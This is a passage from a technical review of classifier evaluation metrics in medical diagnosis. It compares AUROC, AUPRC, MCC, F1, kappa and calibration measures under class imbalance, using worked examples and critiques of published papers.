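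Saito and Rehmsmeier had seen the same pattern and concluded that the ROC curve obscured poor performance. Richardson and colleagues argue that a measure of the classifier should not change when the classifier itself has not. Both are right, but they are answering different questions. A doctor who receives ten times as many false alarms is worse off, even though the classifier tells the two groups apart as well as it did before.

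The link between the two curves is the PPV formula from Bayes' theorem. Richardson and colleagues call precision a linear combination of the two ROC coordinates, which is a slip, since doubling both coordinates would then double the precision. It is a ratio, which Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, writes in terms of those coordinates:

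precision = sensitivity / [sensitivity + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)/*p*]

Doubling both the true positive rate and the false positive rate leaves precision unchanged. Precision also depends on prevalence *p* through the factor (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of healthy patients per diseased one, so a given false positive rate lowers precision more as the disease becomes rarer.

Richardson and colleagues also tried adding easy negatives, which are healthy cases that score below every positive case. If 54 such people, all with a score of 0.05, join the original ten patients, prevalence falls to 6%, as it did with the copies. But now the AUROC rises from 0.833 to 0.983, and average precision stays at 0.83.

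A study that recruits more widely, such as one that tests an ovarian model on more than women awaiting surgery, will usually add some easy negatives. These will probably raise the AUROC, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model is better. Richardson and colleagues think that easy negatives explain why some earlier studies found the AUROC inflated by imbalance. Ecologists who predict where a species lives, for example, can raise the AUROC by enlarging the map to include places where the species obviously could not survive.

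### Dividing by prevalence

In their simulations, Richardson and colleagues tested three ways of correcting the AUPRC for prevalence, and none made it comparable across data sets. One was to divide the AUPRC by the prevalence, which is the AUPRC of a random classifier. *CODE-II* (2025), a study of AI for reading electrocardiograms, uses this correction when it treats an AUPRC of 0.60 for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence as 12 times better than random.

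The ten patients show why. The last column rescales the result so that the baseline becomes 0 and perfection becomes 1.

| Data | Average precision | Minus prevalence | Divided by prevalence | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 healthy patients | 0.83 | 0.43 | 2.1 | 0.72 |
| 60 healthy patients | 0.59 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 0.56 |

The classifier ranks the same kinds of patients in the same order in both rows, but two of the corrections make it look better in the second row and the third makes it look worse. Division particularly favors rare diseases, because at a prevalence of 50% even a perfect classifier scores only twice as high as a random one. How much prevalence lowers the average precision depends on where the false positives fall in the ranking, which differs between classifiers.

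### Ties, interpolation and software

The AUPRC is also harder to calculate than it looks. Points on a ROC curve can be joined with straight lines, because classifying a random share of the patients who score between two thresholds as positive achieves any point on the line between them. This adds true and false positives in a fixed proportion, but precision does not change linearly as they are added, because it is a ratio of counts. It usually drops quickly and then levels off, so a straight line between two points on a precision-recall curve overstates precision.

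The start of the precision-recall curve is also hard to place, because precision is 0/0 when there are no positive calls. Some programs start the curve at a precision of 1, but Sameni shows that it should start at the probability of disease among patients with the very highest scores, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Tests A and B from the previous section, which have only two scores and equal AUROCs, show how much these choices matter. At a prevalence of 20%, their AUPRC is:

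| Method | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Correct interpolation | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Straight lines, starting at a precision of 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The straight lines raise both values and remove the difference between the tests. In a more extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, which has a single operating point at a recall of 0.02, straight lines give an area of 0.50 and correct interpolation gives 0.031.

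These mistakes are common in practice. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) examined ten programs that researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies. For one classifier that labelled whether blood cells were of a certain type, the programs gave six different AUPRC values between 0.416 and 0.684, although most gave the same AUROC.

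Classifiers with many tied scores cause the most trouble because they leave long gaps between points on the curve. One program broke ties by the order of the patients in the input file. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the results of a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first under some programs and last under others. They advise against linear interpolation and ask authors to name the program, its version and its method. An AUPRC without these details is hard to compare with one from another paper, even if the prevalence is the same.

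### Which mistakes each area weights

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas in a form that makes the difference between them easy to see. Pick a diseased patient at random and use that patient's score, *t*, as the threshold. Writing E for the average over all diseased patients, their first theorem is

AUROC = 1 − E[false positive rate at *t*]

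AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × E[false positive rate at *t* / share of all patients who test positive at *t*]

For the four diseased patients in the example, the false positive rates are 0, 0, 0.17 and 0.5. The AUROC averages these rates directly, while the AUPRC first divides each by the share of patients who test positive (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, respectively). Few patients test positive at a high threshold, so dividing by that share gives a false positive there more weight.

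This also lets us interpret the AUPRC as the expected precision when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen patient with the disease. Van Calster and colleagues therefore go a little too far in saying that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation, although no doctor chooses a threshold this way.

The second theorem concerns what happens when a classifier improves slightly. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a healthy patient ranked immediately above a diseased one. The ten patients contain two: the healthy patient at 0.7 outranks the diseased one at 0.6, and the healthy patient at 0.4 outranks the diseased one at 0.3. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC by the same amount, one pair in 24. The effect on average precision depends on which pair it is:

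| Mistake corrected | Gain in AUROC | Gain in average precision, 6 healthy | Gain in average precision, 60 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.192 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

McDermott and colleagues state that correcting the higher of two mistakes in the list always raises the AUPRC more. This is true if precision falls steadily down the list, but there are exceptions when it doesn't. For example, if a list runs four healthy patients, two diseased, one healthy and one diseased, correcting the lower mistake raises average precision slightly more. These exceptions matter little for a useful classifier, because they occur in lists with more healthy than diseased patients at the very top.

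They conclude that the choice between the areas depends only on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance. The last column of the table suggests that this may need qualifying. With six healthy patients, correcting the higher mistake raises the AUPRC 2.6 times as much as correcting the lower one, and with sixty it raises it about 16 times as much. Imbalance isn't the reason the AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the list, but it makes that extra weight much larger in this example.

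### Groups with different prevalences

The third theorem follows from this preference. Suppose a data set combines two groups of patients, and the disease is much rarer in one of them. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate in the low-prevalence group, few patients in that group have high scores, so the highest-scoring patients come almost entirely from the other group. As prevalence in the low-prevalence group approaches zero, the correction that most increases the AUPRC almost certainly involves two patients from the high-prevalence group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore improve them mainly for that group.

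McDermott and colleagues tested this on two simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they corrected whichever mistake most raised the chosen metric, either AUROC or AUPRC, and repeated this for 50 steps. In a more realistic version, they shuffled scores by up to three places, kept the best of 15 shuffles, and did this 25 times. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the group with 5% prevalence, and in the shuffling version it worsened the ranking in the group with 1% prevalence.

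The simulations show that the effect can happen, but they are small. Each group in the shuffles had 100 patients, so at a prevalence of 1% it had about one diseased patient, whose rank alone determined the group's AUROC. Averaging over 20 data sets reduces the noise but does not make the situation more typical.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained many models on four data sets, which covered income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether an advantage for the higher-prevalence group was more strongly associated with a high overall AUPRC than with a high AUROC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where prevalences differed more, the association was stronger for AUPRC, and across the eight comparisons the effect increased with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation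 0.905, P = 0.002). The comparisons are few and not independent, but the trend is in the direction the theorem predicts.

### How the advice spread

McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million arXiv papers, with help from a language model, for the claim that the AUPRC is better than the AUROC under class imbalance. They found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The usual citation was Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but never said that the area under it was better for choosing between classifiers.

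The advice has persisted despite the criticism. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that the AUROC can be misleading under severe class imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as support for preferring the AUPRC.

Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, respond directly to Richardson and colleagues. They compared 20 combinations of classifiers and resampling methods on each of three data sets (credit card fraud, yeast proteins and ozone levels), in which 0.17% to about 3% of cases were positive. AUROCs were often so high that they barely separated good classifiers from poor ones. Imani and colleagues recommend the AUPRC only as a supplement to two measures that use a single threshold.

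Their explanation of the high values is wrong, because the AUROC compares only positive cases with negative ones and so cannot be overwhelmed by comparisons between pairs of negative cases. They also say that almost any reasonable classifier reaches 0.90 to 0.99 under severe imbalance, but Saito and Rehmsmeier's microRNA programs scored between 0.71 and 0.89 at a prevalence of 0.8%, and the weakest classifier in Richardson's simulation has an AUROC of about 0.64 at a prevalence of 1%. High values in the fraud data are more likely to mean that most legitimate payments are easy to recognise, as in the example with 54 easy negatives. Their practical complaint still holds, since a measure that is close to 1 for every classifier gives little help in choosing between them.

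Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, raise a different worry about the AUROC. They scored cases at random, 100 times at each of many class ratios. The AUROC averaged 0.5 throughout but varied more than the AUPRC, and at extreme ratios it could reach about 0.75 by luck. Chance produces deviations this large when a sample has a single positive case, because that case is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Collecting more positive cases would reduce this variation. The AUPRC of a random classifier varies less when positives are rare mainly because nearly all its values are close to zero.

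### Rare diseases and costly errors

McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly experiments. For cancer screening they recommend the AUROC, because the patients a doctor is likely to miss have low scores, which the AUPRC weights least. But the AUROC is only the less unsuitable of the two, since it gives these patients no extra weight either.

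Van Calster and colleagues go further. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and object that the AUPRC ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine because a true negative can be a woman who avoids needless major surgery. This is a weak criticism of the precision-recall curve, since in a given data set every false positive avoided is a true negative gained. It applies better to the area under the curve, which gives false positives a weight that nobody has chosen.

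Rarity gives some support to that view. Test B beats test A if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 20%, but more than 99 times as bad at 1%. If the harms stay the same while the disease becomes rarer, the low false positive rates on the left of the ROC curve become more important, and the AUPRC emphasises them. A partial AUROC also emphasises them, but does not change with prevalence.

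But the AUPRC does this regardless of how harmful missed cases and false alarms are. When a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, A was the better test at a prevalence of 5% and B was better at 20%. A has the higher average precision at both prevalences (0.16 against 0.10 at 5%, and 0.44 against 0.34 at 20%), so a clinic with a prevalence of 20% would choose the wrong test if it relied on average precision. The AUROC would not help at either prevalence, because it is the same for both tests.

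## Do F1, balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC correct for imbalance?

Once a clinic chooses a threshold, it has a single confusion matrix to summarise rather than a ROC curve. Accuracy is a poor summary of that matrix when the disease is rare, because classifying everyone as healthy can have higher accuracy than a useful test. Researchers often use one of six other measures instead. The table gives their values for ADNEX at the 10% threshold, where there were 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives.

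| Measure | Calculation | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.80 |
| Youden's index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy) | 0.59 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | (TP × TN) / (FP × FN) | 37 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.62 |

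F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. If precision is 0.08 and recall is 0.90, the ordinary average is 0.49 but F1 is 0.15. Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas accuracy weights them by prevalence. Youden's index is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which equals the height of the operating point above the diagonal of the ROC graph.

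Kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance. ADNEX classified 65% of the women as positive, and 49% had cancer. If its classifications had been unrelated to which women had cancer, about half would still have been correct (0.65 × 0.49 + 0.35 × 0.51). ADNEX's accuracy of 0.79 is 59% of the way from that chance level to 1, so its kappa is 0.59.

The diagnostic odds ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative likelihood ratio. The odds of cancer were 37 times as high after a positive ADNEX result as after a negative one, but the 95% interval is wide (24.6 to 68.5) because there were only 20 false negatives. MCC is the Pearson correlation between patients' true conditions and the classifier's predictions, each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the disease, and −1 if every prediction is wrong.

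Several of these measures come from other fields. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) traces F1 to ecology, where Dice and Sørensen each proposed it in the 1940s. Cohen designed kappa to measure agreement between two raters, and Matthews used his coefficient in 1975 to compare chemical structures.

### How the measures are linked

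Five of the six depend on the same comparison, between TP × TN and FP × FN. Write D for the difference between these products. Putting Youden's index over a common denominator gives

Youden's index = D / [(TP + FN)(TN + FP)]

The same step for the predictive values gives

PPV + NPV − 1 = D / [(TP + FP)(TN + FN)]

Multiplying the two produces D² over the product of all four totals, which is the square of MCC:

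MCC² = Youden's index × (PPV + NPV − 1)

For ADNEX, MCC is √(0.597 × 0.653), or 0.62. MCC therefore reflects both the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and the predictive values of its positive and negative results.

Balanced accuracy is (Youden's index + 1) / 2, so the two always rank classifiers identically. Kappa also has D in its numerator:

kappa = 2D / [(TP + FP)(TN + FP) + (TP + FN)(TN + FN)]

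Kappa equals Youden's index when half the patients are diseased. It equals MCC when the number of patients the classifier calls positive equals the number who are diseased, and otherwise it is closer to zero than MCC. The diagnostic odds ratio is TP × TN divided by FP × FN. D subtracts the second product from the first, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when D is above zero.

Unlike the other three measures, F1 has no fixed value for a classifier whose results are unrelated to disease status. Calling every patient positive gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. F1 is then 0.02 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.95 at 91%.

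### Two meanings of "robust"

The earlier test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 shows how differently the measures respond to prevalence.

| Prevalence | F1 | Kappa | MCC | Balanced accuracy | Youden's index | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 81 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 81 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 81 |

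The last three columns depend only on sensitivity and specificity, so they stay the same. The first three fall because the share of positive results that are correct drops from 90% to 8%. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that separates the two influences on MCC. With *q* for the share of patients who test positive,

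MCC = Youden's index × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

At a prevalence of 1%, the test calls 10.8% of people positive, so the square root is 0.32 and MCC is 0.32 × 0.80, or about 0.26. As the disease becomes rarer, *p* approaches zero but *q* approaches the false positive rate of 10%, so MCC approaches zero. To reach an MCC of 0.80 at 1% prevalence, a test with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.6%.

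Authors have called both kinds of measure robust to imbalance, but in different senses. In one sense, a robust measure gives no credit to a rule that ignores information about the patients. At a prevalence of 1%, calling everyone healthy gives an accuracy of 0.99, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a Youden's index and kappa of zero. MCC is 0/0 for this rule. Chicco and Jurman set it to zero because MCC approaches zero when the empty cells are replaced with a small number that shrinks towards zero.

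In the other sense, a robust measure keeps the same value when prevalence changes but the classifier does not. Balanced accuracy, Youden's index and the odds ratio do this, but MCC and kappa don't. *VAEBAC*, a recent method for predicting which proteins form amyloid, reports MCC for its "robustness to class imbalance", which can be true only in the first sense. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) also calls MCC robust, but adds that its dependence on prevalence makes data sets hard to compare.

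Neither property makes a measure sufficient. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, its balanced accuracy of 0.90 correctly describes how it performs on the sick and the healthy. But it does not show that, at a prevalence of 1%, eleven of every twelve positive results are false. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the same point about sensitivity and specificity, which offer "only a partial perspective" because they do not depend on prevalence.

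### The case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue for MCC using six invented confusion matrices of 100 people each. The last column below is calculated from the counts in those matrices.

| Case | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| A2 | 5 | 70 | 19 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
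| B1 | 47 | 3 | 5 | 45 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| B2 | 10 | 40 | 46 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| C1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 89 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| C2 | 2 | 9 | 88 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

In case A1, the classifier correctly identifies 90 of 91 sick people but none of the nine healthy people. (The article's text reports one, but the matrix has none.) Its accuracy and F1 look excellent, but calling all 100 people sick would score slightly higher on both. Of the three measures Chicco and Jurman compare, only MCC is low in all six cases.

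The examples are good evidence against relying on accuracy or F1. They don't show that MCC is better than Youden's index, which is also low in every case. In C2, where the classifier misses nine of the eleven sick people, Youden's index is even lower than MCC. Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of the comparison because it is sensitive to the row and column totals, but MCC is also sensitive to them.

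In a 2021 article, Chicco and colleagues make the stronger argument that a high MCC guarantees high sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV, which none of the other measures they consider does. Their example has 90,000 true positives, 10,000 false negatives, nine true negatives and one false positive. Youden's index is 0.80, but only about one in a thousand negative results is correct, and MCC is 0.03.

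The guarantee follows from the formula for MCC². Neither Youden's index nor PPV + NPV − 1 can exceed 1, so when MCC is positive, both are at least MCC², and so is each of the four rates. An MCC of 0.90 therefore means that all four rates exceed 0.81. The guarantee weakens quickly at lower values. An MCC of 0.50 guarantees only that each rate is at least 0.25. ADNEX's MCC of 0.62 guarantees only a minimum of 0.39, but its lowest rate is 0.64.

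Chicco and Jurman also ranked five classifiers on gene activity in colon tissue from 40 people with cancer and 22 without. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC (0.55), while a nearest-neighbour classifier had the highest F1 (0.87) and accuracy (0.80) but an MCC of 0.48. They prefer gradient boosting because its sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.69) are closer together than those of the nearest-neighbour classifier (0.92 and 0.52). But in 100 people with the same share of cancers, the nearest-neighbour classifier would find 4.5 more cancers and raise six more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed cancer is considered more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

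The ranking is also unreliable. Each test set held about 12 people, and the ten random splits used to average the results all drew on the same 62 people. In the 2021 article's repeat of the exercise on these data, the MCC of a radial support vector machine rose from 0.29 to 0.42. This increase is almost twice the gap between gradient boosting and the nearest-neighbour classifier in 2020.

### Should MCC replace the AUROC?

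In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) propose abandoning the ROC curve, mainly because a classifier with a high AUROC can have a low PPV or NPV. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on three sets of patient records and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Patients | AUROC | MCC | Weakness at a threshold of 0.5 |
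|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 0.781 | 0.135 | PPV close to zero |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.875 | 0.128 | low specificity |
| Liver cancer | 0.657 | 0.144 | very low NPV |

They say that a reader who saw only the AUROCs would think all three classifiers very good. This is doubtful for the one with an AUROC of 0.657, since most of the labelling schemes quoted earlier would not call that good. They also simulated about 70,000 classification tasks and found that when the AUROC was close to 1, MCC ranged from about 0.2 to 1. They attribute the low values mainly to heavily imbalanced data, where a few mistakes in the smaller class hardly change the AUROC but lower MCC sharply.

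These results show that the AUROC and MCC measure different things, which is a reason to report other measures alongside the AUROC but not to drop it. The AUROC describes how well the scores rank patients, while MCC describes the verdicts at one threshold. In the ten-patient example, the AUROC is 0.833, and MCC is 0.41 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.61 at 0.8. If every score were divided by ten, the AUROC would stay the same, but MCC at 0.5 would be zero by convention. A low MCC at 0.5 can therefore mean that the classifier is poor or just that the threshold doesn't suit it. Chicco and Jurman used 0.5 throughout because it is conventional, and they list this among MCC's limitations.

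One of their hypothetical examples, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.9, a PPV of 0.12 and an NPV of 0.3, is also much less likely than it sounds. The predictive values add up to less than 1, so Youden's index must be negative, which means the classifier does worse than random guessing at that threshold. Its AUROC could still be 0.9, but only if it called fewer than 4% or more than 98% of patients positive at that threshold.

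### What a low MCC means

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (Zhu, 2020) makes the opposite criticism, concluding that MCC "deteriorates seriously" when classes are imbalanced and is unsuitable for such data. The fall in MCC from 0.80 to 0.26 in the earlier table is an example. As with the AUPRC, whether this is a defect depends on what the measure is for.

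Chicco and Jurman (2023) concede that MCC depends on the class ratio. They also prove that MCC approaches zero at extreme prevalences for any sensitivity and specificity, although perfect tests are an exception. If specificity is exactly 1, MCC instead approaches the square root of sensitivity as the disease becomes rarer.

The 2021 article shows how this can mislead someone comparing publications. Classifier A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 and an MCC of 0.4 in a study with 50% prevalence. Classifier B has 0.80 for both but an MCC of 0.3, because only 5% of the patients in its study have the disease. If both were tested on the same patients, B would have the higher MCC at either prevalence (0.6 against 0.4 at 50%, or 0.3 against 0.2 at 5%). Chicco and colleagues advise using Youden's index to compare classifiers across data sets. They add that it may be best to ignore MCC when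 researchers choose the number of healthy controls, since the prevalence is then arbitrary.

A low MCC also doesn't mean that a classifier is close to guessing. Chicco and colleagues imagine students who copy some of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Youden's index equals the share they copied, however many of the correct answers are yes, but MCC can be far from that share. In another of their examples, a test finds 100 of 101 sick people and clears 94,900 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its MCC is 0.14 because only 2% of its positive results are correct. Yet a positive result makes disease 19 times as likely as before, and a negative result all but rules it out, so the test could be very useful as a first screening step.

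Van Calster and colleagues object that MCC is hard to interpret. It doesn't translate into a number of patients, and very different results can produce the same value. The test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has an MCC of 0.26 at a prevalence of 1%, and so does a test with 0.63 for both at a prevalence of 50%. Researchers familiar with MCC might be better able to compare values within one data set, but they still couldn't tell which of these two tests an MCC of 0.26 describes. Chicco and Jurman partly accept this, and advise publishing sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV with MCC because readers can't tell from MCC why a classifier did badly.

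*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an example in which adding errors raises MCC from 0 to 0.07 and kappa from 0 to 0.02. This can happen only with three or more classes, because with two, an extra error either lowers D or leaves it unchanged, so neither measure can rise from zero.

### The criticism of F1

F1 has no term for true negatives. If ADNEX had had no true negatives and its other three counts had stayed the same, its F1 would still be 0.82, but its MCC would drop from 0.62 to −0.11. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the summary measures for 9,261 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy, the odds ratio, kappa and MCC ranked the combinations similarly, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, while F1's correlations with the other measures were only 0.64 to 0.69.

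F1 also changes if the labels are swapped. At a prevalence of 1%, the test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has an F1 of 0.15 when disease is the positive class and 0.95 when health is. For ADNEX, the two values are 0.82 and 0.76. The other five measures stay the same. Some researchers average the two F1 values to remove the asymmetry, but Chicco and Jurman cite evidence that this is biased and say it is far from standard practice.

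Swapping the positive and negative labels is a minor problem in most diagnostic studies, because the disease is the obvious positive class. It matters more if a classifier distinguishes two types of tumour and neither is the natural positive class. Chicco and colleagues themselves consider F1 more relevant than MCC when the positive class matters more. F1's asymmetry is then intentional, because a high score should depend on finding positives.

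Ignoring true negatives also matters less within a single data set, because F1 still counts every false positive. But comparing F1 between data sets can be badly misleading, as case A1 shows, because F1 is high whenever most patients are diseased and the classifier calls nearly everyone positive. Some tasks have no sensible count of true negatives. A program that marks lesions on a scan, for example, leaves countless healthy spots unmarked, so Van Calster and colleagues exempt lesion detection from their criticism.

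### How many false alarms is a missed case worth?

None of the six measures lets a doctor specify how harmful each error is. Instead, each has its own trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a small change to a classifier finds one more diseased patient but causes some extra false alarms. The table shows how many extra false alarms would leave each measure unchanged, first for ADNEX and then for the test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in 10,000 people.

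| Measure | ADNEX, 49% prevalence | Example test, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 1.0 | 12 |
| Balanced accuracy, Youden's index | 1.1 | 99 |
| F1 | 1.4 | 12 |
| MCC | 1.6 | 23 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 5.7 | 109 |

For balanced accuracy, the number of extra false positives that cancel out one extra true positive is the ratio of healthy to diseased patients. For F1 it is 2/F1 − 1, so it depends on how good the classifier already is, which resembles Hand's objection to the AUROC.

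The 10% threshold for ADNEX implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, finding one more cancer while adding six false alarms would be an improvement, but it would lower every measure in the table. Correcting for imbalance does not fix this, because missing a disease does not become ten times worse when the disease becomes ten times rarer. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, imbalance is a property of the patients and does not determine the harms, which depend on the decision.

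Chicco and Jurman reply that they recommend MCC only when positives and negatives are equally important, although they would still report it when they are not. Equal importance is unusual in diagnosis, and MCC doesn't define it consistently, since one extra detected case offsets 1.6 false alarms in the first column and 23 in the second.

Tests A and B show how this affects the choice between two classifiers. A has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and B has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. At a prevalence of 20%, balanced accuracy, Youden's index and the odds ratio are the same for both, but A has the higher F1 (0.60 against 0.51), kappa (0.50 against 0.32) and MCC (0.50 against 0.40). *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains the difference in MCC. When two classifiers have the same Youden's index on the same data, MCC is higher for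 the one whose results are split less evenly between positive and negative. A classifies 20% of patients as positive, and B classifies 50% as positive.

That article recommends replacing MCC with expected cost, which weights each kind of error by its harm. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, B has the lower expected cost, although A scores higher on F1, kappa and MCC.

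## Are the predicted probabilities right, and which measures reward that?

The 10% threshold for ADNEX works as intended only if one in ten women with a predicted risk of 10% has cancer. Even a classifier that ranks patients perfectly can give them the wrong probabilities.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model gives each of the 400 a probability of 30% and each of the 600 healthy patients a probability of 20%. Every diseased patient has a higher probability than every healthy one, so the AUROC is 1. But a doctor using these probabilities would treat nobody if the threshold for treatment were 50%, and everyone if it were 10%.

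Some common methods tend to produce this kind of error. Naive Bayes, for example, multiplies the likelihood ratios of a patient's findings as if they were independent among the diseased and among the healthy. If two findings always occur together and each has a likelihood ratio of 5, the method multiplies the odds of disease by 25 instead of 5. At a prevalence of 10%, a patient with both findings gets a probability of 74% when it should be 36%. Flach calls the method's likelihood estimates "woefully poor" but notes that it often ranks cases well. He advises treating its output as a score that still needs converting into a probability.

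### Measuring calibration

The simplest check of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which divides the number of patients with the disease by the sum of the predicted probabilities. In the invented example, 400 patients have the disease and the probabilities add up to 240, so the ratio is 1.67. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report a ratio of 1.23 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29). The model predicted about 353 cancers among the 894 women, but there were 434.

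A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the individual probabilities are right. If the model in the example gave 55% to the diseased and 30% to the healthy, its probabilities would add up to 400, but both percentages would be wrong.

Two further measures come from a logistic regression of the true outcomes on the model's predictions:

log odds of disease = *a* + *b* × log odds predicted by the model

The calibration slope is *b*. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If it is above 1, they are too close to the average. (An appendix table by Van Calster and colleagues reverses these, but their main text is right.) The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. It is positive when the model underestimates risk and negative when it overestimates it.

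ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right. Its intercept of 0.81 means its predicted odds were too low by a factor of about 2.2. On that estimate, a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of about 20%.

A calibration plot shows which predicted probabilities are too high or too low. It puts the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the disease on the vertical axis, either for groups of patients with similar predictions or as a smoothed curve. Accurate predictions follow the diagonal. The ADNEX curve is almost entirely above it, so the model underestimated risk for nearly everyone.

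The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the grouped plot to one number:

ECE = Σ (share of patients in the group) × |average prediction − observed share with the disease|

In the invented example, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. For ADNEX, it is 0.091. Its average prediction was 0.09 below the prevalence, so nearly all of this error is the same underestimation that the O:E ratio shows.

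The ECE depends on how researchers form the groups, and it does not show the direction of the error. It is also too high in small samples, because chance differences in either direction count as errors. When Van Calster and colleagues simulated data sets of 1,000 people, a model with exactly the right probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033. They recommend a calibration plot, preferably smoothed, over any single number. They also advise against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test, because its P value does not measure the size or direction of the error and depends heavily on the number of patients.

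### The Brier score and log loss

Good calibration is not enough either. A model that gives every patient the prevalence as their risk has an O:E ratio of 1 and follows the diagonal, but it can't tell one patient from another. The Brier score and log loss cover both calibration and discrimination. Write *s* for a patient's predicted probability and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Then

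Brier score = average of (*s* − *y*)²

log loss = average of −[*y* × ln *s* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *s*)]

Lower is better for both squared error and log loss. They differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a patient with the disease has a predicted risk of 10%, the squared error is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.3. If the predicted risk is 1%, the squared error rises only to 0.98, while the log loss doubles to 4.6. A prediction of exactly zero for someone who has the disease makes the log loss infinite.

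Both measures can also be read as averages over decisions. Suppose, as in Hand's analysis, that a false alarm has a loss of *c*, a missed case has a loss of 1 − *c*, and the doctor acts when the predicted probability is at least *c*. For a healthy patient with prediction *s*, the doctor raises a false alarm at every *c* up to *s*, and the losses add up to ∫₀ˢ *c* d*c* = *s*²/2. For a diseased patient with prediction *s*, the doctor misses the disease at every *c* above *s*, and the losses add up to (1 − *s*)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss when every value of *c* has equal weight.

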